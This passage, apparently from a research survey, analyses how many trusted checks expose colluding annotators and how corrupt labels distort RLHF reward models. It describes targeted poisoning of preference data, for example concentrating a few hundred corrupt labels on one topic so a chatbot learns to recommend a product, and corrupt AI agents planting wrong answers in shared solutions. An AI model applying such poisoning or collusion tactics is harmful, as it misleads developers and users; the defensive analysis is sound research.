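With m camps and k checks, if each false camp is wrong on at least a fraction d of the items, the chance that any of them passes is at most

(m − 1)(1 − d)ᵏ.

Each extra check multiplies this chance by 1 − d. At d = 20%, three extra checks roughly halve it, which is enough to make up for a list twice as long. The table gives the number of random, error-free checks that keeps the chance at or below 1%:

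| Honest share | Largest number of camps | False camps wrong on 20% of items | On 5% | On 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 21 | 90 | 459 |
| 20% | 5 | 27 | 117 | 597 |
| 10% | 10 | 31 | 133 | 677 |
| 1% | 100 | 42 | 180 | 916 |

A platform that is unsure what share of its annotators are honest should assume a low one. Planning for 10% instead of 20% adds only four checks in the third column. But if the platform plans for 20% and only 10% are honest, the honest camp may be too small to make the list.

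The checks test a camp's answers, whatever its members' motives. If a camp of liars passes 30 random checks, it has probably told the truth about most items, and the platform can use its labels for those.

If honest annotators make mistakes, their camp may fail a check too, so the platform has to choose the camp with the most matches. Suppose the honest camp is wrong on 5% of items and each of four false camps is wrong on 25%, with independent errors. The platform then needs about 46 checks (by a normal approximation) to be 99% confident of choosing the honest camp, compared with 21 if the honest camp were always right.

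Charikar and colleagues show that a method that uses trusted data can also be turned into one that produces a list of candidate answers. If k verified points are enough to find the answer, a designer who has none can repeatedly draw k points from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and list the resulting answers. If a fraction α of the data is honest, all k points in a draw are honest with probability αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ draws are likely to include a good one. With 20% honest data and k = 3, the list has about 125 candidates.

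### Checking items on which annotators disagree

Random checks rarely catch an adversary who lies about only a few chosen items. If a camp lies about ten of the 10,000 chatbot answers, 30 random checks have a 3% chance of including one of the ten. A platform can do much better by checking items on which the camps disagree. If the honest camp is always right, each of these checks eliminates at least one false camp, so four checks are enough for five camps.

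Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, build a method on this idea. In a simplified version, 20 of 100 annotators are honest and never wrong. If more than 80 agree on an item, at least one of them is honest, so their answer is right. If the larger side has 80 or fewer, the platform asks the expert and removes everyone who was wrong.

Each such check removes at least 20 corrupt annotators and no honest ones. If the larger side was wrong, at least half of the annotators leave, and if the smaller side was wrong, at least 20 leave. The platform then repeats this with a lower cut-off, equal to the number of remaining annotators minus 20, and needs at most four checks in total. Colluders can avoid removal only by telling the truth or by lying in such small numbers that the majority is still right.

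Zeng and Shen use the method to train a classifier that can label new items. They prove that the number of trusted checks does not grow with the amount of data, even if 80% of the annotators are adversarial. However, honest annotators must have an error rate below α/16, or 1.25% when 20% of annotators are honest. The limit is this strict because an honest annotator who makes a mistake on a checked item could be removed along with the colluders.

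Zeng and Shen also give an example of an honestly mistaken majority. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, more than 60% of respondents gave the wrong answer with high confidence.

### The 2016 algorithm for sparse ratings

In a large project, nobody labels every item, so the platform cannot simply compare annotators' answers to find the camps. If each annotator rates 20 random items out of 10,000, two annotators have only 0.04 items in common on average. The algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looks for patterns across the whole table of ratings. It selects the best items, for example the top half, in five steps:

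1. The platform assigns each annotator about k random items, and never more than 2k.
2. Software enters the ratings in a table with one row per annotator and one column per item, with zeros for missing ratings.
3. It then fills in a second table, which marks the top items for each annotator. It chooses marks that fit the observed ratings, but limits how many different patterns the rows can follow.
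4. The manager rates a number of random items after everyone else has finished.
5. The software scores each row by the manager's ratings of the items marked in it. It keeps the best rows, up to the assumed number of honest annotators, and combines them into one selection.

The third step works because honest annotators rank the items in roughly the same way, so their completed rows should be nearly identical. Identical rows form a block of rank one. The software limits the table's nuclear norm, which is easier to optimise than rank but also favours tables with few distinct patterns. This lets the software use one annotator's row to fill gaps in another's, even when the two share no items. The limit can't be too tight, because an adversary can create up to 1/α reordered copies of the honest block, and the limit must allow a table that contains all of them.

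The software also limits the number of marked items in each row. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top ratings to half the items would have more influence than an honest annotator who liked only 10% of them.

By the end of the third step, the honest rows should form one large cluster, and there can be at most 1/α clusters of that size. The manager's ratings then show which cluster to trust.

Let n be the number of annotators, m the number of items (at least n), β the fraction of items to select, and ε the acceptable loss of average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds with 99% probability if the numbers of ratings are at least of the following order:

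per annotator: (m/n) × 1/(βα³ε⁴)

by the manager: ln(1/(αβε))/(βε²).

Neither number grows if the crowd and the set of items grow in proportion. Doubling both leaves m/n unchanged, so each item still receives as many honest ratings as before. The manager's work stays the same because there are still at most 1/α large clusters to choose from, and the precision of a random sample depends on its size rather than on the total number of items.

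The bound on ratings per annotator is still far too large to be practical. With 20% honest annotators, β = 1/2, ε = 0.2 and as many items as annotators, the formulas give about 196 ratings by the manager and 156,250 by each annotator, leaving out constant factors. If the honest share falls to 10%, the manager's ratings rise only to 230, but each annotator's rise eightfold.

Steinhardt and colleagues say their bound for annotators is probably not the best possible. They hope for a formula that would give about 200 ratings in the first example, but have not proved it. They do show that the manager's number is close to the minimum when α is no larger than β.

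Honest annotators do not have to give the same ratings as the manager, as long as they tend to prefer the same items. If they match the manager's yes-or-no ratings only 60% of the time, the guarantee still holds, but the permitted loss of quality is three times as large as if they always matched.

### Later results: smaller honest shares and more accurate lists

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) shows how small the honest share can be when each annotator labels only r random items. The labels are yes or no, and each honest label is independently wrong with probability p.

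Any r items have 2ʳ possible combinations of answers. Among the annotators who labeled the same r items, a share of at least α(1 − p)ʳ should give the right combination. If this is more than 1/2ʳ, software can rule out every combination that has a share of 1/2ʳ or less, and the right one will survive. At least one combination must go, because the 2ʳ shares add up to 1 and can't all be above 1/2ʳ. The condition α(1 − p)ʳ > 1/2ʳ rearranges to

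α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

Doing this for every group of r items leaves only a limited number of substantially different answer sets for the whole project. Trusted labels on some random items then show which set is close to the truth.

| Items per annotator | Honest share needed if honest labels are never wrong | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 51% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 18.6% |
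| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

At or below these shares, the adversary can make every combination equally common. For two items and 25% error-free honest annotators, the adversary can split the other 75% equally among the three wrong combinations, so the data contain no information about which combination is right.

The smallest thresholds are of little practical use, because the method needs more than nʳ annotators for n items when each annotator labels r of them. For 1,000 items, that is over a million annotators if each labels two items and over 10³⁰ if each labels ten. The number of trusted labels needed is more manageable. With two items per annotator, 5% permitted error and 99% confidence, one of the paper's formulas gives about 210, ignoring constant factors, regardless of the number of items.

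Some of the recovered answers may still be wrong. Meister and Valiant give an example in which the crowd's data show only that no group of r items is entirely false. Up to r − 1 items could then be false, and finding them requires checking a substantial fraction of the items.

The title of *A Data Prism* refers to another use of the method. A company with a mixed survey of customers could learn what students prefer by hiring a few students to rate some randomly chosen products. The students' ratings serve as the trusted checks, so the method recovers the preferences of whichever group the company chooses to trust.

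Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, ask whether a longer list can contain a more accurate candidate. They assume that the honest data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction. For a list whose length is at most a fixed power of 1/α, an error of order √ln(1/α) is unavoidable. To reduce the error to ε, the list needs a length L of order

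exp(ln²(1/α)/ε²),

where the exponent omits a constant factor. Chen and colleagues prove both that such a list exists and that no much shorter one is enough. They also show that about (ln L)/ε² trusted data points can then pick out an accurate candidate.

With 20% honest data and the constants set to 1, the list must have about 13 candidates for an error of one standard deviation and about 32,000 for an error of half a standard deviation. The number of trusted points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so the second case needs about 41. But a designer who averages trusted points instead needs only about D/ε² of them to estimate D qualities, or 12 for three qualities at ε = 0.5. The list therefore saves trusted data only when there are many qualities to estimate. The method also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows exponentially with L, which makes the longer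 list unrealistic.

### Letting agents correct a shared solution

All these methods use answers but not the reasons for them, such as the objection in the hotel example that there were too few rooms. *The Consensus Trap* tests a way to use such objections before the group settles on an answer.

Five AI agents take turns writing one solution. Each agent reads what the group has written so far and adds at most 100 tokens (roughly 75 words), so an honest agent can correct a mistake before the next agent continues. The group writes five solutions this way, and the most common final answer is used.

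The experiments used five AI models and six benchmarks covering mathematics, logical deduction and keeping track of shuffled objects. In the main experiments, the corrupt agents' prompts included a confident statement that a particular wrong answer was correct. When three or four of the five agents were corrupt, shared solutions were on average 25.1 percentage points more accurate than a vote among separate answers. When one or two were corrupt, the difference was 0.1 points. In the most striking case, three corrupt agents reduced the accuracy of voting on the shuffled-objects task to 0.8%, while shared solutions reached 89.1%.

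The researchers also compared shared solutions with debate, in which each agent writes a complete answer, reads all five answers and then writes a revised one. With a corrupt majority, debate was only 4.0 points more accurate than voting and 21.1 points less accurate than shared solutions, although it could use twice as much text. When the agents wrote the second round as shared solutions, accuracy rose by 14.8 points. In a debate, agents write complete answers before reading each other's, and when most agents are corrupt, most of the arguments the honest agents read come from corrupt ones.

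### When two honest turns outweigh three corrupt ones

Proposition 2 of *The Consensus Trap* gives a condition under which an honest minority can improve a shared solution. Let R be the smallest average improvement that an honest turn makes, and D the largest average damage that a corrupt turn does, over the situations in which those turns occur. With two honest agents and three corrupt ones, a full round improves the solution on average if

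2R > 3D.

The good an honest turn does must therefore be more than 1.5 times the harm a corrupt turn does. With one honest agent and four corrupt ones, it must be more than four times the harm. For any number of agents, the solution improves on average if the corrupted share of turns is below R/(R + D). This limit is above one half whenever R is greater than D.

Honest turns may have this advantage on a mathematics problem because a correct equation restricts what later agents can plausibly write. The researchers tested this on 32 mathematics questions, with three corrupt agents out of five. After each turn, they measured how strongly an uncorrupted copy of the model favoured the right answer over the planted one. An honest turn raised the log-odds of the right answer by 0.352 on average, and a corrupt turn lowered them by 0.047. The net change per round was

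2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56,

which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.75. However, only 57% of rounds moved in the right direction. These figures are also averages, while R and D are worst cases, so the experiment does not prove that the condition holds.

Voting among many shared solutions to a question tends to help if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most of the solutions are wrong. In a test with one model and three corrupt agents, a single shared solution was right 59% of the time, and a vote among 40 was right 73% of the time. With four corrupt agents, a single solution was right 40% of the time, and a vote among 40 was right about seven points less often.

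### Stronger instructions and adaptive adversaries

Shared solutions did less well when the corrupt agents received a strict command to choose the wrong answer. The table averages the published results over all five models and six benchmarks:

| Corrupt agents out of five | Gain over voting with confident advice, in points | Gain over voting with a strict command, in points | Accuracy of voting with a strict command | Accuracy of shared solutions with a strict command |
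|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 | 86.1% | 75.3% |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 | 8.0% | 16.7% |

Under a strict command, shared solutions were wrong more often than right whenever most agents were corrupt. Sharing also reduced accuracy when corrupt agents were a minority, because it let them interfere with the honest agents' work. If a designer knows that either two or three of the five agents are corrupt, shared solutions do better on these averages only when the chance of three is above about 27%. The researchers recommend ordinary voting unless a corrupt majority is plausible.

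Even under the strict command, the corrupt agents followed a fixed instruction and did not plan how to exploit the procedure. An adversary who knew the rules might use its first turn to end a solution with the wrong answer. If each agent starts one of the five solutions, three corrupt agents could do this in three solutions and win the final vote.

All six benchmarks also had answers the researchers could check and tasks with steps another agent could verify. On a question of taste, or a factual question no agent can investigate, the exchange argument would apply to the reasons as well as the answers.

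### When trusted checks fail

Trusted checks can be wrong, whether they come from a person or a tool. If an expert makes random mistakes on 5% of checks, an honest camp that is always right will match the expert on 20 out of 20 checks only 36% of the time, so a rule requiring a perfect record would usually reject it. Choosing the camp with the most matches and adding more checks can solve this problem.

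More checks do not help if the expert makes the same mistakes as a false camp. For example, the expert may consult the same AI assistant that members of the camp copy. Each check then makes the platform more confident in the wrong camp. Relying on trusted checks also gives an adversary a reason to target the expert, since bribing one expert may be cheaper than bribing hundreds of annotators.

Checks also fail if colluders can recognise them. If a platform reuses the same 30 test questions, colluders can share the list, answer those questions correctly and lie about everything else. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this by having the manager rate random items after the annotators have finished. They also point out that questions with a known answer do not suit open-ended tasks such as translation, where several answers may be equally good.

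The checks must also represent the items that the platform wants to protect. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are about medicine, and a false camp lies about all of those and nothing else. If the expert checks 30 random answers, the camp passes 0.1% of the time. If the expert draws from a pool in which only 5% of answers are about medicine, the camp passes 21% of the time, and if the expert avoids medical questions, the camp always passes. A platform that is especially worried about one topic should therefore draw a separate random sample from that topic.

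For some questions, no trusted judgement exists. If the platform wants to know what the uncorrupted annotators prefer, it cannot learn this from an expert's own preference. It needs at least a few annotators whom it knows to be honest and representative of the other honest annotators. Without them, it can still return up to five candidate answers when 20% of annotators are honest, but it cannot reliably choose among them.

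## Applying the limits to feedback that trains AI systems

Feedback for training chatbots combines most of the difficulties described so far. Developers collect thousands of comparisons from people they do not know, few people judge each pair of outputs, and often no expert can say which output the honest annotators prefer. Corrupt comparisons can also do more damage than a single wrong verdict, because a reward model trained on them then scores outputs that no annotator has seen.

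### From corrupt votes to a reward gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting gap between the scores of two outputs is the logarithm of the odds of the pooled votes. Suppose a fraction h of honest annotators prefers output A to output B, and a corrupted share c of all annotators votes for B. Then

r(A) − r(B) = ln [(1 − c)h / (1 − (1 − c)h)].

The scores influence the chatbot through training, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, fully optimised training multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). With h = 80%, the results are:

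| Corrupted share of annotators | Votes for A | Reward gap | Change in the odds of A, β = 1 | Change in the odds of A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | × 4 | × 1,000,000 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 | × 1.8 | × 315 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | none | none |
| 40% | 48% | −0.08 | × 0.92 | × 0.45 |

At 20% corruption, A still scores higher, but the gap has shrunk by more than half. The gap disappears at 37.5%, which is the honest-margin threshold for an 80–20 split. At 40% corruption, B leads by only 0.08, but with a weak penalty that is enough to cut the odds of A by more than half.

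### Corruption concentrated on one topic

Corrupt labels can be a small share of a dataset and still be the majority on one topic. Suppose 1,000 of a developer's 100,000 comparisons, or 1%, are corrupt. If an adversary spread those labels evenly, a gap of 1.39 would fall only to 1.34. But if all 1,000 concern a topic with 1,500 comparisons, they make up two thirds of the labels on that topic.

Suppose the comparisons on this topic are all about whether a chatbot should recommend a certain product, and 80% of the 500 honest labels are against it. With the corrupt labels included, there are 400 labels against the recommendation and 1,100 for it, a log-odds gap of about 1.0 in the product's favour. Just over 300 corrupt labels, or 0.3% of the dataset, would have been enough to create a majority for the recommendation. In practice, a reward model generalises between topics, so honest labels elsewhere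 may weaken the attack, or the corrupt ones may affect other topics.

For this kind of attack, the number of corrupt labels is more informative than their share of the dataset. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* states its limit as a maximum number of flipped labels, which the developer must specify in advance. Its method uses only one label per example, so it cannot dilute a flipped label by collecting more labels for the same example. Research published in 2025 similarly found that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training data can matter more than their share.

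### Reward models and the Borda count

When a reward model ranks many outputs, an adversary can also push A below B by voting against A in its comparisons with other outputs. This is possible because the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define as an output's average probability of beating the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, they prove this for reward models fitted to pooled comparisons that depend on hidden context, meaning information the model is not given, such as who the annotator was or whether the annotator was told to choose the more helpful answer or the more harmless one.

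The best-fitting scores make each output's predicted average win rate match its observed one, apart from a correction for a penalty on large scores. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the outputs with the highest scores must be those that won most often. This proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any output any score.

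In the earlier example of Borda's 1/m tolerance, 11 corrupt annotators out of 100 were enough to put B ahead of A on a list of ten, although the other 89 ranked A first. A reward model fitted to the same rankings also wrongly scores B above A, because B wins 90.1% of its comparisons and A wins only 89%.

Because a chatbot has a practically unlimited number of possible outputs, a limit of 1/m leaves practically no tolerance for swaps between outputs that honest annotators rank next to each other. Larger moves require more corruption. To move an output to first place from a fraction q of the way down a very long list, an adversary needs a corrupted share of about q/(1 + q), which is 9% for an output a tenth of the way down and 50% for the worst one. The comparison with voting is imperfect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the objection that an election has a separate,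 fixed set of candidates, while a chatbot's outputs are related to one another and the model changes as developers collect data.

How developers collect labels also matters. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each pair has only one label, or if the developer replaces several labels with their majority verdict, the reward model follows Copeland's rule, which ranks an output first if it beats every other output.

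But a single label records only one person's choice. In the example with 11 corrupt annotators, if a random annotator judges each of A's nine comparisons, A wins all nine only 35% of the time. If five random annotators vote on each pair, A wins all nine about 90% of the time, but the developer has to pay for five times as many labels.

A strange ranking can arise even when nobody has attacked the data. Ge and colleagues show that if scores must be a linear function of an output's features, the Bradley–Terry fit can rank one output above another that every annotator prefers. They propose an alternative, based on Copeland's rule, that always respects unanimous preferences.

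### Limiting the damage from corrupt comparisons

Corruption-robust learning tries to limit how far a given amount of corruption can worsen an AI system's behaviour. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, provide the starting point for feedback in the form of comparisons. Their attacker inspects a finished dataset and alters up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the outputs as well as the labels. In outline, their method has three steps:

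1. Fit a reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that it explains best. The software fits a model, sets aside the comparisons that look least likely under it, refits, and repeats.
2. Find all the reward models that explain the data almost as well.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these models.

The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent the behaviour that matters. If no comparison involves medical advice, for example, the data can't show how to reward it. The table leaves out constants, which grow with the number of features and the length of the task, so only the proportions between the errors are meaningful:

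| What the data cover | Error grows roughly as | Value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature | ε | 0.01 |
| The features that matter for the desired behaviour, with an extra condition on their averages | √ε | 0.1 |
| The features that matter for the desired behaviour | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

Thin coverage of one feature weakens the guarantee, even when the data cover every feature. If each comparison tests a single topic, the measure of coverage, ξ, is the share of comparisons about the rarest topic, and the error grows with ε/ξ. If 1% of all labels are corrupt and the rarest topic has 1.5% of the comparisons, ε/ξ is two thirds, the same as the corrupt share on the product topic above, where all the corrupt labels were about that topic. Mandal and colleagues' theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε, so for this dataset it applies only if at most 0.3% of labels are corrupt. With 100 equally common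 topics, the limit would be 0.2%.

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied systems that learn from numerical rewards instead of comparisons. They proved that with d features and a share ε of the data corrupted, no method can guarantee an error below the order of dε, even if the attacker alters only the rewards. They also proved that when the data's coverage is incomplete, no method can adapt to an unknown ε. A developer therefore needs to estimate ε before training, and imperfect detectors make that estimate uncertain.

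*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* extends this work to several interacting AI agents, such as autonomous vehicles. The error is again nearly proportional to ε with full coverage, but it grows as √ε if the data cover only a stable combination of behaviours and the ways one agent could depart from it. In both cases, the error also grows with the number of agents.

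It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. The proofs for comparisons assume that rewards are linear functions of known features. Mandal and colleagues tested their method only in a simulated grid world, and they call a test on large language models interesting but challenging.

### Reducing the incentive to lie

Annotators may also misreport their preferences because they want the chatbot to suit them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can work under the Borda count. Someone who slightly prefers B to A can help B by voting against A in every comparison, including those where they think A is better.

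A method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods are not strategyproof. For one of these methods, it gives an example in which a single annotator makes the result almost arbitrarily bad by falsely claiming a strong preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

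They also prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

For example, suppose each of ten annotators has a different favourite output, worth 1 to that annotator and nothing to the others. An eleventh output is worth 0.99 to everyone. If the developer follows any one annotator, the average satisfaction is 0.1, while the eleventh output would give 0.99. Choosing the annotator at random still gives an average of 0.1. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a strategyproof method.

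Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their algorithm fits a separate reward model for each annotator and takes the median of each feature's weight across annotators. Because those weights are uncertain, it chooses the behaviour that does best in the worst case.

The median gives annotators little reason to exaggerate. Suppose five annotators give the feature "detail" weights of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4. If the annotator with weight 3 claims 30 instead, the average rises from 1.2 to 6.6, but the median stays at 1. That annotator can move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would make the chatbot less detailed when they want more detail.

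This protection relies on strong assumptions. Rewards must be linear, and the chatbot must be able to adjust each feature independently, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail. Each annotator must also supply enough varied comparisons. With d features, k annotators and n comparisons from each, the possible gain from lying is of order √(d/n), and the loss of average satisfaction is of order

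√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

if we leave out logarithms and the effect of coverage. Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second, and the two are equal when n = k³. For 100 annotators, that means a million comparisons each. The formula is an upper bound, so the algorithm may need far fewer in practice.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also relaxes the requirement. It proposes a method that limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, without eliminating the gain.

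| | Corruption-robust learning | Strategyproof learning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest target | the preference behind the uncorrupted data | the average satisfaction of all annotators, including those who misreport |
| What dishonest annotators may do | alter a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way | misreport to get a result they like better |
| Main assumptions | linear rewards, good coverage and a known limit on ε | linear rewards, independently adjustable features and many comparisons per annotator |
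| Promise | an error that grows with ε | little or no gain from lying |

As with random dictatorship, strategyproofness does not stop bribed annotators from voting as they were paid to. It guarantees only that no individual gains by lying, so a group that lies together might still gain.

### Recruiting annotators and choosing what to check

Both kinds of guarantee take the pool of annotators as given, but whoever recruits them can influence the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that annotators may be strategic or ideologically motivated, and that a platform's contracting process may affect who they are. If one contractor supplies 40% of the annotators on a topic, it can reverse an 80–20 honest preference by telling its workers how to vote.

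A developer can reduce this risk by recording which contractor supplied each label and allowing at most two of the five annotators on any comparison to come from the same contractor, so that no contractor has a majority by itself. But if two annotators from one contractor both vote for the wrong answer, the right answer wins only when the other three are all right. If each of those three is right 80% of the time, this happens 51% of the time.

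Recruitment can skew the result even if everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose one unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grants, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grants would add 3.2 units per customer on average. The reward model still scores leaving them out 1.39 higher, because comparisons record which output people prefer but not how much the choice matters to them.

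Trusted checks are most useful on topics with few labels, on close votes, and wherever a wrong answer would do serious harm. A few dozen random checks are usually enough to expose a camp that lies on a fifth of the items. A developer that divides 100,000 comparisons into 50 topics and checks 30 from each needs 1,500 checks, or 1.5% of the total.

Software can also help find places where hidden groups disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. When they tested it on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, one version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to visible features in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined.

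They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A version of their method that scored each output at the low end of its range did so 13.4% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. A developer can use a wide range of scores to find disagreement, but not to tell whether it comes from colluders, sincere dissenters or unclear instructions.

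### Removing dissenters

Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority can make a reward model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose 100 sincere annotators split 80 to 20, which gives a reward gap of 1.39. If a filter removes 15 of the 20 dissenters, the split becomes 80 to 5 and the gap doubles to 2.77, so the model learns much stronger agreement than the annotators actually had.

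*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common filters that identify spammers by their labels. Most spammers gave labels distributed much like those of good annotators, so the filters often removed annotators with minority opinions instead. With most filters, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few annotators.

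*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that tries to separate spam from systematic disagreement between groups. In simulations, its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with their true competence and were about equally accurate for minority and majority members. The method was still less accurate at recovering the minority's labels, partly because some items had too few minority annotators, and more spam made this worse. A developer who wants to protect a minority's views may therefore need to recruit more of its members.

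Filtering annotators for consistency can also change what a reward model learns. In the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would therefore make a chatbot trained on the ratings stricter.

But keeping every annotator means keeping some answers that reflect no real preference. In another dataset, PRISM, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a few items to find such answers. They warn that this cannot detect when annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from each other but each does so consistently.

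### The pluralist objection

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a threat, because a group that disagrees with the majority is not an adversary, and a rule that minimises its influence may suppress a legitimate view. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. It could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

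Chua and colleagues asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI-written responses to 107 prompts. Three people judged the three responses to each prompt, and each person could accept any number of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each had majority support, meaning that two or more judges accepted them. A method that keeps only the most popular response would discard the others with majority support. The responses in one of the three positions came first on only 14 prompts but had majority support on 73.

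The 79% figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it may seem, because generous judging alone could produce a similar figure. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement were an independent random event with that chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have at least two responses with majority support. The study shows that several responses are often acceptable, and participants' written explanations provide some evidence of why.

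The reply to the pluralist objection is that a developer has to define the honest target before calling anyone corrupt. If the target is a fact, such as whether a dose is poisonous, sincere dissenters can be wrong without being adversaries. If the target is the preference of the uncorrupted annotators, sincere dissenters' preferences are part of it and their votes must count. The developer may also choose a set of acceptable answers as the target, or a mixture of each group's preferences, weighted by group size. "Corrupt" then describes people who misrepresent their own judgement or vote under several identities, whichever answer they support.

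The limits on robustness still apply to a pluralist target. Suppose a developer promises that any view held by at least 20% of annotators will appear in 20% of the chatbot's answers on a disputed question. If 20 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer B, B should appear in a fifth of the answers. If somebody has paid those 20 to choose B, the labels are identical, so B still appears in a fifth of the answers. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the labels, such as who recruited the 20 annotators and who paid them.
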